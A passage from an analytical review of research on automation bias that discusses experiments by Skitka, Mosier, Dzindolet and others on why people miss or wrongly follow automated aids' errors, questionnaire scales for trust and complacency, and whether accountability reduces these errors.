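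In the conclusions of the NASA report, which also draw on several later experiments, Skitka traces both kinds of error to vigilance and diffusion of responsibility. She writes that people tend to give the aid the main responsibility for monitoring, even after being trained that the decisions are primarily theirs. This is a fair description of what the students did. Her account is also simpler than one that needs a separate belief for each kind of error, because someone who has delegated the monitoring will both miss the events the aid misses and fail to check the ones it reports.

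However, students could have delegated the monitoring and still felt fully responsible for it. Reminding them of their responsibility should have reduced their errors if they had stopped feeling responsible, but it might have changed little if they had not.

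## Choosing between a computer and a gauge when both reliabilities are stated

The simulator study counted a commission error whether or not the student had looked at the gauge, and the questionnaire asked about the AMA in general, not about what students had looked at. Skitka's NASA report includes three further studies designed to find out whether people fail to look at the gauges, or look and believe the computer anyway. In these studies, students read a short story instead of using the simulator. A computer and a set of gauges disagreed in the story, and students chose which to follow.

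Skitka calls the failure to look a "short-circuited analysis" because the person acts on the computer's message without seeking other evidence. Discounting means noticing the contrary evidence but giving it too little weight because it doesn't come from the computer. The authority hypothesis, in its plainest form, predicts discounting, since people who revere the computer should side with it even when they can see the gauge reading. The difference also matters to designers, because a more prominent gauge could help people who don't look at it but would do little for those who discount it.

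The studies also addressed the possibility that students in the simulator obeyed the AMA's false messages because they would rather do something than nothing, regardless of who or what suggested it. Those messages told students to press something, while the gauges usually showed that nothing needed doing.

### Which engine to shut down

Seventy students imagined that they were airline pilots. In the scenario, they hear a bang and smell smoke, and the aircraft becomes hard to handle. The on-board computer flashes a message that engine 1 is on fire and recommends turning it off, but the gauges show engine 1 as normal and engine 2 as failing. With only two engines, shutting down the wrong one is very risky. Skitka based the scenario on an incident in the simulator study *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992). The study's results suggested that crews gather less information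 when a checklist encourages them to rely on it to determine the aircraft's state.

Before choosing, the students had to show that they understood what the computer and the gauges each recommended, so they could hardly overlook the gauges. They then made 18 choices. For each, Skitka stated how often the computer and the gauges were each right (50, 80 or 90 percent) and whether the nearest airport was close or far. In places she gives the highest value as 99 percent, but this does not affect the argument. She scored a choice as +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges, so an average of zero means no overall preference.

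In one choice, the computer is right 50 percent of the time, the gauges are right 80 percent of the time, and the airport is far away. If exactly one engine is failing, both were equally likely to fail, and the computer and gauges err independently, the chance that the computer is right and the gauges are wrong is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The chance of the reverse is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The gauges are therefore four times as likely to be right, and the student should shut down engine 2, for a score of −1. A distant airport makes a mistake more serious but does not change which engine is more likely to be failing.

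Most students followed whichever source was more reliable, and the distance to the airport made no difference. When the computer and the gauges were equally reliable, students favored the computer very slightly, but no more than chance could explain. The average over all choices was 0.01.

Individual students' averages clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, not around zero, and Skitka takes this to mean that some people systematically prefer gauges and others computers. A simpler explanation may be that students followed the more reliable source and broke ties in opposite ways. A student who always follows the more reliable source will choose the computer six times and the gauges six times, which cancels out. In the remaining six choices, the reliabilities are equal. Always siding with the computer in these ties gives an average of 6/18, or +0.33, and always siding with the gauges gives −0.33.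 Tie-breaking cannot explain the errors in the simulator, where the gauges were the more reliable source.

### Stopping the car, shutting down the reactor

In the engine story, both sources recommended an action. Skitka wrote the other two stories so that one source called for action and the other implied that nothing was wrong. In the car story, an on-board computer warned that the engine was overheating and told the driver to stop, while the gauges read normal. Other students read a version in which the gauges showed the trouble and the computer found none. The driver was in either a safe neighbourhood or a dangerous one, so the risk was in stopping. In the nuclear story, students chose whether to shut down a reactor that might be overheating. The risk there was in doing nothing, which could release radioactivity in half of the choices.

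| Story | Students | Stated reliabilities (%) | Average preference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft engine | 70 | 50, 80, 90 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Car | 69 | 50, 80, 90 | −0.01 | 0.51 |
| Nuclear plant | 61 | 80, 90 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

Students again followed a more reliable source more often than a less reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer. But in the car and nuclear studies, the near-zero averages combine two groups with opposite preferences. In the nuclear study, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. An average of *m* means that students followed the computer in (1 + *m*)/2 of their choices, so they chose to shut down the reactor about 68 percent of the time, whichever source recommended it.

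In the car study, this preference for action sometimes overrode the stated reliabilities. When the computer signalled them to stop and the gauges were equally reliable, students followed the computer in 59 to 66 percent of choices, depending on the reliability. When the gauges were more reliable, students still followed the computer in 21 to 44 percent. They preferred stopping only in the safe neighbourhood. In the nuclear study, students preferred a shutdown at both levels of risk, but much more strongly when there was a danger of radioactivity.

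Skitka treats this as a bias and concludes that people decide less rationally than many suppose. That seems too harsh, because it sometimes makes sense to act on the less reliable source. Suppose the computer is right 80 percent of the time and reports overheating, the gauges are right 90 percent of the time and report nothing, and the chance of overheating was 50 percent beforehand. The chance that the reactor is overheating is then 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 percent. A shutdown is worthwhile if ignoring real overheating would be more than 2.25 times as bad as a needless shutdown. If the chance of overheating was only one percent beforehand, ignoring it would have to be about 223 times as bad. A shutdown might be reasonable even then, if it would cut off electricity for some hours and ignoring real overheating would release radioactivity.

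### From no preference to no checking

Skitka argues that if people made commission errors because they discounted gauges, they should have favoured the computer in the stories too. They did not, so the students in the simulator must have obeyed the false messages without checking them. On this account, too little monitoring causes both commission and omission errors. She calls this the most encouraging result of the research because it should be easier to get people to look at a gauge than to change how they weigh what they see.

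The finding of no preference is fairly precise for the engine story. With 70 students and a standard deviation of 0.35, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from about −0.07 to 0.09, which corresponds to following the computer in 46 to 55 percent of choices. For the nuclear story, the upper limit is about 60 percent. A preference for computers too small for these studies to detect could not explain why students in the simulator followed 65 percent of the AMA's wrong instructions over gauges they knew to be accurate.

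This is good evidence against the idea that people give a computer's reading more weight than a gauge's simply because it comes from a computer, but much weaker evidence against the idea that people believe automation is infallible. People who have just read that a computer is right half the time can't easily go on thinking it infallible, so stating the reliabilities may have removed the belief being tested. A general faith in machines could have had much effect on people's choices only when the two stated reliabilities were equal.

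Belief in the machine could also have an effect earlier, before there is any contrary evidence. Someone who expects the AMA to be right has less reason to look at the gauge. Belief would then be one cause of the failure to check, and the correlation between accuracy belief and commission errors would be expected. This effect could not appear in the stories because they gave everyone the gauge reading.

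The preference for action is another difficulty for the argument. A needless button press had almost no downside for the simulator students, and the students in the car study preferred action of this kind. Some students in the simulator might have seen the normal gauge and pressed the button anyway, to be on the safe side. An experimenter could test this with false messages that tell people to do nothing, and Skitka recommends looking for the action preference in a simulator. The preference cannot explain the omission errors, though, since those consist of doing nothing.

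### Choices on paper and choices at a console

The students in the story studies had no joystick to handle and no deadline. Each also answered a series of nearly identical questions in which little changed except the percentages, which made it natural to compare the numbers. At a console, a person first has to notice that the computer and the gauge disagree, and the two reliabilities aren't shown beside the conflicting readings.

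People's written answers can also differ from their actions, as they did for the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message. The scenario studies collected only written answers, so they show that students can weigh a computer against a gauge sensibly, but not that they would do so while flying.

Experiments with real deadlines suggest that time pressure matters even when people can see the evidence. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants accepted or rejected automated advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. They judged the advice less accurately with 12 seconds than with 25. A display that made the automation more transparent helped overall but did not remove the harm from time pressure. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*,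 found that an aid can reduce the effect of time pressure only if its advice comes after the person's own assessment, whereas in the flight simulator the advice came first. But Rosbach and colleagues (2024) describe the research on time pressure and automation bias as conflicting, so the stories' lack of a deadline may not be their main weakness.

### Records of what people looked at

Recording what people look at is a more direct way to separate failing to look from discounting. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) did this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, using a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Engineering students had to find the cause of each fault, most of them with an aid that proposed a diagnosis. They had to click on a tank or flow meter to see its reading, so the computer logged every reading they opened. Eighteen of the 42 students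 with an aid accepted its first false diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without one identified the same fault correctly.

Seven of those 18 students had skipped at least one of the readings they needed, but the other 11 had opened all of them and still followed the aid. Manzey and colleagues suspected that many of the 11 had looked at the readings without noticing what they showed, rather than discounting them. The students who erred had spent no longer than usual on each reading, whereas those who caught the mistake had slowed down.

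They tested this in a second experiment with 88 students, which Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had first reported in *Misuse of automation* in 2010. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the aid's false diagnosis, and the student then had to say what the readings had been. Of the eleven students who accepted the diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings, and four had opened them but could not report them correctly. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and that student could not give a clear reason.

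Deliberate discounting therefore seems to be rare, as Skitka concluded, but people can open the correct reading and still make the error. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), 45.9 percent of the medical students who opened a drug reference that contradicted a false alert followed the alert anyway.

Three of the four students who misreported the readings said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the false diagnosis implied, when it was actually much lower. They may have paid no attention to the readings and later used the diagnosis to fill the gap in their memory. But the diagnosis may also have biased how they perceived the readings, without their consciously rejecting any evidence.

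The second experiment also bears on whether beliefs about a machine affect how people check it. All the students had heard that the aid was not perfect, and half of them also saw it fail at the start of the session. Two of these 44 students accepted the later false diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44. Among those who worked with the aid for two hours, the students who had seen it fail opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 percent for the others. Trust among the students who saw the early failure fell sharply, then slowly recovered as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but they kept checking almost everything. If trust alone decided how much people check, their checking should have declined as their trust returned.

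## Expecting machines to be nearly perfect: soldier-detection experiments and belief scales

Skitka told the students in her scenario studies how often the computer was right. Operators of a new aid seldom know this, so they rely on what they expect of machines in general. In the late 1990s, Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues at Cameron University and the US Army Research Laboratory measured those expectations using photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma.

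### What students expected before they began

Each student in these experiments viewed about 200 slides on a computer screen, each for about three quarters of a second, and had to say whether a soldier was there. Roughly half the slides showed a soldier in camouflage, who was sometimes easy to see and sometimes well hidden. The others showed only terrain. An automated aid called a "contrast detector" supposedly scanned each photograph for contrasts that might come from a person. It displayed the word "present" with a red circle or the word "absent" with a green one.

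In one experiment, Dzindolet and colleagues told half the students they would see the contrast detector's answers and the other half they would see the previous participant's. They told both groups that the aid was not perfect. Before the first slide, each student estimated how many errors the aid would make in 200 trials. The average estimate was 14.19 for the machine and 46.17 for the person, while guessing would produce about 100. The students therefore expected the machine to be right about 93 percent of the time and a fellow student about 77 percent.

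Participants who expected 14 errors from a machine they had not yet seen at work thought highly of it, but they did not believe it was infallible. The accuracy they expected was close to the AMA's actual 94 percent accuracy in announcing events, which students who had used the AMA for an hour estimated at about 81 percent. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the figures fit the idea that people start with high expectations of a machine and lower them, perhaps too far, once they have seen it fail.

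Dzindolet and colleagues called the students' optimism a "bias toward automation". This term is easily confused with automation bias, which concerns how people use an aid's output rather than what they expect of it. Later researchers mostly call the expectation the perfect automation schema.

The size of the gap also depends on which human the machine is compared with. The previous participant was another student with no special skill at spotting soldiers. *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment with simulated medical X-rays, in which the advice was described as coming from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Participants trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice. Much of the difference between 14 and 46 may therefore reflect a low opinion of untrained students. An operator choosing between the machine and an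 experienced colleague might well expect more of the colleague.

### Advice before the answer and advice after it

In another experiment, the machine's answer appeared after each slide and before the student gave their own. The experimenters told one group of students that the machine was accurate 60 percent of the time, another group 75 percent and a third 90 percent. Students could take as long as they liked to answer. They erred with a probability of .27 when the machine was wrong and .13 when it was right, and all three groups erred more often when it was wrong. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that misuse was more common than disuse.

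A student who ignored the machine would have been wrong equally often whether it was right or wrong, provided the student's mistakes did not fall on the harder slides. The gap therefore suggests that the advice changed the students' answers, but it does not show whether they followed the advice too much. A student who always followed the 90 percent machine would be wrong on 10 percent of slides. At the average probabilities of error, 0.27 when the machine was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, a student with the same machine would be wrong on (0.1 × 0.27) + (0.9 × 0.13), or about 14 percent. These students would have done better by following the machine more. With the 60 percent machine, students would be wrong on about 19 percent of slides, compared with 40 percent if they always followed it. Nobody can tell whether they relied on this machine too much without knowing how well they would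 have done alone.

The calculation is rough because it applies the overall averages to each group. Dzindolet and colleagues also estimated the probabilities from a curve that takes the students' confidence into account, instead of simply counting wrong answers. A stricter approach compares people's performance with that of an ideal decision-maker who combines the two sources. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* used this approach and confirmed earlier findings that people with an aid do worse than they could. Such a shortfall can come from following the aid too much or too little.

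Dzindolet and colleagues then had students view each slide, answer and rate their confidence before seeing the machine's answer. After all the slides, some students learned how many errors they and the machine had made. Each student chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the machine's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Of the students who had learned that the machine was far more accurate, 81 percent chose their own decisions. Similarly, Moes and colleagues found in 1999 that 67 percent of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues compared reliance on automated and human aids in three experiments with nearly 275 students.

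Students lost little money by relying on themselves instead of a more accurate machine. If a student had made 40 errors and the machine 20, the machine would get on average one more trial in ten right, which was worth 50 cents. Some students also gave reasons that had little to do with accuracy. In one of the experiments, 24 of the students with a human aid (44 percent) and nine of those with a machine (17 percent) wrote that they felt morally obliged to rely on themselves. One explained that it seemed "more 'fair'" to earn coupons for their own performance. Another 23 percent of participants in one experiment said they trusted the machine less than they trusted themselves.

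Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, later sorted such choices by cause. Operators may not realise they can choose between the machine and manual work, may misjudge which would do better, or may knowingly choose the worse one. Students who trusted themselves more despite the figures misjudged the options. Those who wanted to earn their own coupons seem to have known that the machine was better and turned it down. Beliefs about the machine's accuracy can explain only misjudgement, so a theory of reliance based only on such beliefs will miss some of what people do.

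The experiments do not establish that people over-rely on advice they see first and under-rely on advice they see afterwards, because they differed in more than the order. When the advice came first, students judged each slide with the machine's answer in front of them. When it came afterwards, they made a single choice, for money, between two finished sets of answers, with no slides left to look at. Dzindolet and colleagues call the evidence indirect. Isolating the effect of order would require assigning it at random and keeping the rest of the task the same.

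Recent work with AI advice also finds considerable under-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, and their rates of following incorrect advice were only 9.0 and 3.9 percent. The researchers measured how often people switched their answers, so the advice seems to have come after a first judgement, as it did for the students who preferred their own answers. But the comparison between the two kinds of error depends on how often the AI was right, because people have more chances to reject good advice if most of the advice is good.

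### The 2001 framework, step by step

Dzindolet and colleagues combined these results with research on human groups in a framework that begins with an operator comparing the aid with themselves. The operator's estimate of the aid depends on how good it really is and on the bias toward automation. Their estimate of their own ability depends on how good they really are and on self-serving biases, since people tend to overrate themselves. The result of the comparison is the aid's "perceived utility". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes the perception that a system is superior to one's own judgement among the reasons users may follow incorrect advice.

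Lee and Moray found some support for the comparison when they had people run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. Each of the plant's three subsystems could run automatically or under manual control. People's use of the automatic controls depended on how they rated the automation relative to themselves. Yet they rarely changed their choice during a session, even after a failure, although one would expect them to if they kept updating the comparison.

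The framework also suggests why people do not always rely more on a more reliable aid. If operators rate their own accuracy at 80 percent, raising their estimate of the aid's from 50 to 65 percent should not change how much they rely on it. In two simulated flight studies in the 1990s, however, people over-relied on a monitoring system whether it was right 87.5 percent of the time or only 56.25 percent. To fit the framework, people with the poorer system would have had to rate themselves even lower than that system or overlook most of its failures. People whose system alternated between the two levels relied on it appropriately. Singh and colleagues, who ran one of the studies, suggested that the fluctuations had made them sceptical.

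Perceived utility affects how much operators trust the aid and, by changing how dispensable they feel, how hard they work. Shepperd's expectancy-value theory explains effort by three factors: expectancy, the sense of being needed; instrumentality, the prospect of a reward if the group succeeds; and outcome value, the importance of the result minus the burden of working for it. To vary instrumentality, Shepperd offered some groups a reward if they were among the best seven of ten, and others only about a 1 in 200 chance of winning one. People with the poor odds did less well, even though they put their chances at about 1 in 4. Dzindolet and colleagues count "cognitive overhead", the trouble of switching between manual and automatic operation, as part of the burden. When expectancy, instrumentality or outcome value is low, the operator can be expected to leave more of the work to the machine.

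An easy task can also make people feel dispensable. Harkins and Petty asked people, working alone or in groups of nine, to think of uses for either a knife, which is easy, or a detached doorknob, which is hard. Group members came up with fewer uses for the knife than people working alone did, but not for the doorknob. Dzindolet and colleagues infer that people loaf less when a task seems to need everyone.

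Together, these steps could explain several of the correlations in the flight-simulator study. A student might think the AMA makes their responses more accurate, find the task easy, conclude that the AMA hardly needs help, stop checking the gauges, and later agree that it let them off-load responsibility. Beliefs, difficulty, effort and responsibility would then be stages in one process rather than rival causes.

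A hard task could either increase or reduce reliance on the aid. It lowers people's estimate of their own ability, which makes the aid look better by comparison, but it also makes their contribution seem necessary. Dzindolet and colleagues do not say which effect is stronger, so their framework could explain more errors among students who found the task easy or among those who found it hard. The link between ease and commission errors in the flight simulator is therefore weak support for the framework.

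Responsibility is also less prominent in the framework than one might expect. Dzindolet and colleagues call the motivational part "Diffusion of Responsibility", but it covers dispensability, cost and effort, and does not separately include the feeling of being answerable. A night watchman with a good alarm system may think his rounds are almost pointless and still know that he will have to explain any burglary. If he checks less because his rounds seem dispensable, showing him what the alarm misses might help more than reminding him of his duty.

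The evidence that Dzindolet and colleagues had in 2001 was strong for some links and missing for others:

| Proposed link | Evidence in 2001 |
|---|---|
| People expect fewer errors from a machine than from another person | Slide experiment: 14 expected errors against 46 |
| People follow advice more if they see it before answering | Indirect comparison of separate slide experiments |
| People rely on an aid they rate above themselves | Mixed: the juice plant supports it, the coupon choice does not |
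| A superior aid makes the operator feel dispensable | Human groups only |
| An easy task makes people feel dispensable | Human groups only |
| More simultaneous tasks increase over-reliance | Simulated flight tasks |
| Less effort leads to more reliance on a machine | No direct test |
| Higher stakes reduce reliance | No experiment; some Gulf War soldiers said they had turned their automated systems off |

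The evidence on simultaneous tasks comes from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, who found over-reliance only among people with two other tasks to perform by hand. This could be because extra tasks make checking more effortful and so weaken the motive to check, or because people wanted to check but could not look at everything. The links that matter most for diffusion of responsibility, from a superior aid to feeling dispensable and from there to less effort, had not been tested with a machine.

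### Measuring the schema by questionnaire

The average of 14 expected errors describes a group, but researchers need a score for each person to find out whether those who expect the most of machines are also the ones who err. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Huber, Lee and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first questionnaire for this purpose. It has two parts: a high-expectations part, with statements such as "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions", and an all-or-none part, with statements such as "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken".

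Researchers had supposed that people with a strong schema lose more trust when a machine errs. If so, these people should make opposite mistakes at different times. They have little reason to check the machine before they notice a failure, and afterwards they may reject an aid that is still useful. A study that only adds up errors over an hour could then find no correlation with the schema, even if the schema strongly affected each person's behaviour.

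Huber and colleagues tested this in two studies in which people filled in the questionnaire, worked with imperfect aids and reported their trust. Those who scored high on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after errors, but those with high expectations did not. The two parts of the questionnaire correlated so weakly that the researchers suggested treating them as separate traits, with all-or-none thinking as the better measure of the schema. This complicates the infallibility explanation, because the statements about high expectations are the closest to a belief in infallible machines.

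In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) gave the questionnaire to 475 online workers. The alphas were only 0.69 for high expectations and 0.64 for all-or-none thinking, and the statements did not divide neatly into the two parts. The correlation between the parts, corrected for unreliability, was 0.60, far higher than in the earlier samples.

Respondents averaged 2.65 for high expectations and 2.70 for all-or-none thinking on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so the typical respondent mildly disagreed with both sets of statements. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about one person in forty averaged 4 or more on high expectations. The same people agreed fairly strongly with statements like "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to", averaging 3.92. These results are consistent with the soldier experiments,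 because a person can expect a machine to be right 93 percent of the time and still deny that machines are *always* accurate. However, a belief in strict infallibility seems too rare to explain errors that most people make.

Gibson, Capiola and colleagues wrote new statements for both parts of the schema and obtained acceptable reliability. Answers to the new scale were more consistent, but it predicted people's view of a system's trustworthiness, their intention to rely on it and their willingness to endorse its use only about as well as the old scale did. None of these three outcomes measures how many events people missed or what they checked.

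There is also reason to doubt that errors damage trust in machines especially badly. In the X-ray experiment by Rieger and colleagues, people lost trust after a failure and regained it when the advice improved, and they were no less forgiving of the AI than of the human advisers. In the 2025 driving study *How Can I Trust You?*, trust dropped after the automation first failed but was rising again ten seconds after a second failure ended. Since trust can change within a minute, a fixed trait is unlikely to predict very precisely how someone will behave over an hour.

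### Measuring complacency potential

Complacency potential is a person's general tendency to monitor automation too little. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the first scale for it in 1993. They wrote 100 statements, and four readers reduced them to 16, which 139 people then answered. Most of the statements are about confidence in particular machines, as in "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller". Others mention video recorders and library card catalogues, which many people now have no opinion about.

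Singh and colleagues found that the answers fell into four groups, which they called confidence, reliance, trust and safety. Many later researchers combined all the answers into one score. When Merritt and colleagues gave the 12 published statements to 475 respondents, neither the four groups nor a single score fitted the answers well. The alphas for reliance, trust and safety were below 0.4, compared with 0.85 or higher in 1993. Studies have found correlations between complacency potential and people's performance or error detection, but the scale is so unstable that it is hard to know which attitude was responsible.

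Merritt and colleagues therefore wrote ten new statements about dividing attention when one is busy. The answers formed two scales, which correlated at only 0.14. "Alleviating workload" is about whether to use automation at all, for example "Automation should be used to ease people's workload". "Monitoring" is about whether to watch it once it is running, for example "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time". The low correlation means that people who are glad to hand over work will not necessarily neglect to check it. The old scale correlated at 0.54 with alleviating workload and at 0.05 with monitoring, so it seems to have mainly measured people's enthusiasm for using machines.

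Two of the new statements concern responsibility. Respondents largely agreed that they should pay attention to an automated aid's performance even when it can help them, with an average of about 4.0 out of 5. They agreed much less that they were *likely* to watch automation carefully when they had a lot to do, with an average of about 3.25. On average, they still leaned slightly towards saying they would watch it, but less firmly than they agreed that they should.

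To test the scales, Merritt and colleagues asked respondents how often they would monitor the automation in five imaginary situations, such as riding in a self-driving car or using the autopilot of a full passenger jet. The correlation with expected monitoring was −0.38 for the monitoring scale, −0.25 for high expectations, −0.09 for all-or-none thinking and −0.08 for the old complacency scale. They describe the direction inconsistently, but the scoring of the statements indicates that people who thought monitoring was a waste of time expected to do less of it. Together, the old complacency scale, both parts of the schema, general trust in machines and a liking for multitasking accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in people's answers. Adding the two new scales raised this to 16 percent.

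These figures are modest, even though the test was easy. Respondents answered both sets of questions in the same survey, and someone who has just called constant monitoring a waste of time is unlikely to say they would do a lot of it. Merritt and colleagues recommend testing the scale against real behaviour, for instance by tracking eye movements. Attitudes do not always match behaviour. In *Can I get a second opinion?*, a study of a medical screening task, people's traits predicted how much they said they trusted the automation but not how much they used it. An employer who used such a questionnaire to choose operators would therefore have very little evidence that it predicts omission or commission errors.

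### From belief to blame

If belief in perfect automation and a weaker sense of responsibility are stages in one process, people who think automation is perfect should also assign it more of the responsibility. Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026), in *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, looked for this connection. Their 48 participants read short descriptions of a human analyst working with an AI system and divided responsibility between the two, before and after an error came to light. They also answered questions about their belief in perfect automation and their expertise in AI.

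People with a stronger belief in perfect automation blamed the analyst less and the AI more. This was true both before and after the error, which matters because a feeling that arises only after an error cannot explain why someone failed to check beforehand. Self-rated expertise made no significant difference before the error, but afterwards the self-described experts blamed the AI more.

People who think a machine nearly perfect blame it more when it fails, possibly because they see the task as the machine's job and so think the analyst had no particular reason to check. An operator who saw their own work this way would have a reason not to look at the gauges. Disappointment may also play a part, since a failure is more striking in a machine expected to be flawless, but it would not explain the difference before the error.

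However, these blame judgments do not measure monitoring errors, because the participants were judging someone else's conduct in a written story and had nothing to monitor themselves. A person who excuses an analyst for trusting the AI may still monitor carefully, particularly if they would have to answer for the result. Gonzalez and colleagues also measured the belief without varying it, so some other attitude, such as a general interest in technology, could explain both the belief and the blame. To connect blame with monitoring errors, a researcher would have to give the same people a task like the flight simulator and see whether those who blame the AI most are also most likely to miss what it fails to report.

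## Holding pilots and students accountable for their monitoring

If operators err because they feel that the machine shares the job, holding them accountable for the result should reduce their errors. Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues tested this in the 1990s by telling some airline pilots and some students that they would have to explain their conduct afterwards. This seemed to reduce errors among the students but not among the pilots.

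### Why having to explain oneself might help

*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) describes responsibility as an obligation and accountability as being prepared to account for what one did. In an example from *Check the box!*, a recruiter is responsible for selecting qualified people and may also have to justify the choice. A student in the flight simulator could accept that monitoring the gauges was their job without expecting to be questioned about it. Telling people they are responsible may therefore have less effect than telling them they will be questioned. In the hiring study, an instruction about responsibility made no significant difference.

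Much of the case for accountability comes from experiments on how people judge each other. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people who expected to justify their judgements gave less weight to whatever they had learned first and were less inclined to explain someone's behaviour by character alone. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, likens people's reliance on early information to automation bias. The comparison fits the flight simulator quite well, since a student could read the AMA's message before looking at the gauge. Cummings also notes that the earlier experiments did not involve technology, so it was unclear whether their results would apply to automation.

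Accountability does not always make people think harder. When Tetlock's participants had to defend an opinion to someone who disagreed, they sometimes thought about it in a more complex way and sometimes just shifted their opinion. According to Wilkins, a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability helped most when people learned of it before deciding and did not know their audience's views. Operators often do know those views. If a manager has championed a new system, an operator can guess that following it will be easier to defend than overruling it.

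### Airline pilots and the interview after the flight

For *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had 25 airline pilots fly scenarios in a NASA simulator of a "glass cockpit", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The researchers told some pilots that they would have to justify their performance and use of the automation in an interview after the flight.

The automation failed several times without alerting the pilots. For instance, it loaded the wrong altitude after an air traffic control clearance, and it did not properly carry out a heading change. Pilots could catch these failures by comparing the displays with the clearance, but they missed about 55 percent of them. The opportunity for a commission error came with the false engine-fire message, after which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine.

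The prospect of an interview made no significant difference to performance, but the sample was so small that only a very large effect was likely to show. If the researchers split the 25 pilots about evenly, they had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations, and a much smaller chance of detecting a moderate one. The engine fire provides stronger evidence. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, so the interview cannot have prevented many of those who expected it from doing so.

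Mosier and colleagues then compared the pilots by how accountable they said they had felt. Pilots who reported an internalised sense of accountability for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, regardless of what the researchers had told them to expect.

The link between feeling accountable and checking is a correlation, because nobody assigned the pilots their feelings. It therefore does not establish that accountability works once people take it to heart, and it has the same weaknesses as Skitka's correlations for off-loaded responsibility. Conscientiousness may cause both the checking and the feeling, or the checking may produce the feeling. The researchers also made this comparison after the planned one had found nothing, which makes a chance result more likely.

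The two findings could still both be true if the interview barely changed how accountable the pilots felt. Suppose each extra point of felt accountability, on a seven-point scale, prevents 0.3 errors. Two pilots who differ by four points, because of temperament or training, will then differ by 1.2 errors on average. If announcing an interview raises felt accountability by only half a point, the two groups will differ by 0.15 errors, too few to detect with 25 pilots.

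There are good reasons to expect a small change. Airline pilots have to pass regular simulator checks, where an examiner watches them and they can lose their licence if they fail. Pilots may therefore feel examined when researchers record their flight in a NASA simulator, whatever instructions they receive. Both groups of pilots would then feel evaluated, and one would also expect an interview. Students may feel evaluated in a laboratory too, though they have less reason to, because their careers do not depend on how well they fly.

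### Cues that were never there

When the pilots described how they had decided to shut down the engine, about two thirds recalled at least one sign of a fire that the simulator had never shown. Some students in Manzey and colleagues' space-capsule task later misremembered a reading in much the same way.

These pilots may have honestly misremembered what they saw. A real engine fire usually comes with several indications, and a pilot who believes there was a fire may fill in the rest from experience. But false memories are a problem for any attempt to hold people accountable through interviews. A pilot could sincerely justify the shutdown by citing a cue that never appeared, and an interviewer without a recording of the displays would have no reason to doubt it. The pilot would still believe they had verified the warning, and might respond the same way next time.

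The pilots' memory errors also cast some doubt on their descriptions of themselves. Someone who can misremember what was on the screen a short time ago can presumably also misremember how accountable they felt while looking at it.

### Students accountable for different things

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the student experiment in 2000 as *Accountability and automation bias*. The students did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Some students would have to justify their overall performance, some the accuracy of their responses, some their response times and some their performance on the tracking task. Others would not have to justify anything.

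Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed or tracking did not reduce these errors. Cummings adds that greater accountability improved overall task performance, so the students apparently did not neglect their other tasks to catch the aid's failures.

Two earlier conference papers compare participants by how accountable they felt. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, describe concurrent experiments with students and commercial pilots. In both, participants who perceived themselves as accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, likewise report less automation bias among people who perceived themselves as accountable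 for their accuracy or performance. These comparisons are correlational, even if accountability was assigned at random, because they group people by what they perceived. The 2000 article is stronger evidence because it compares students by what the experimenters told them.

Because the students were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to conclude that the right kind of accountability caused them to make fewer errors. This does not show that diffusion of responsibility had caused the errors, because having to face an interviewer gives people a new reason to be careful, which could make up for boredom, haste or too much faith in the aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed omission errors to lapses of vigilance, and commission errors to a mixture of neglecting other information and believing that the aid's judgement was superior.

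A better test would give only half of the students an aid and make half of each group accountable. If the aid causes errors by making people feel less responsible, accountability should help the aided students much more than the others. If accountability just makes everyone try harder, the unaided students should improve too. But unaided students made so few omission errors in Skitka's earlier simulator study that the task would have to be harder to leave room for improvement.

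### Why the pilots and the students may have differed

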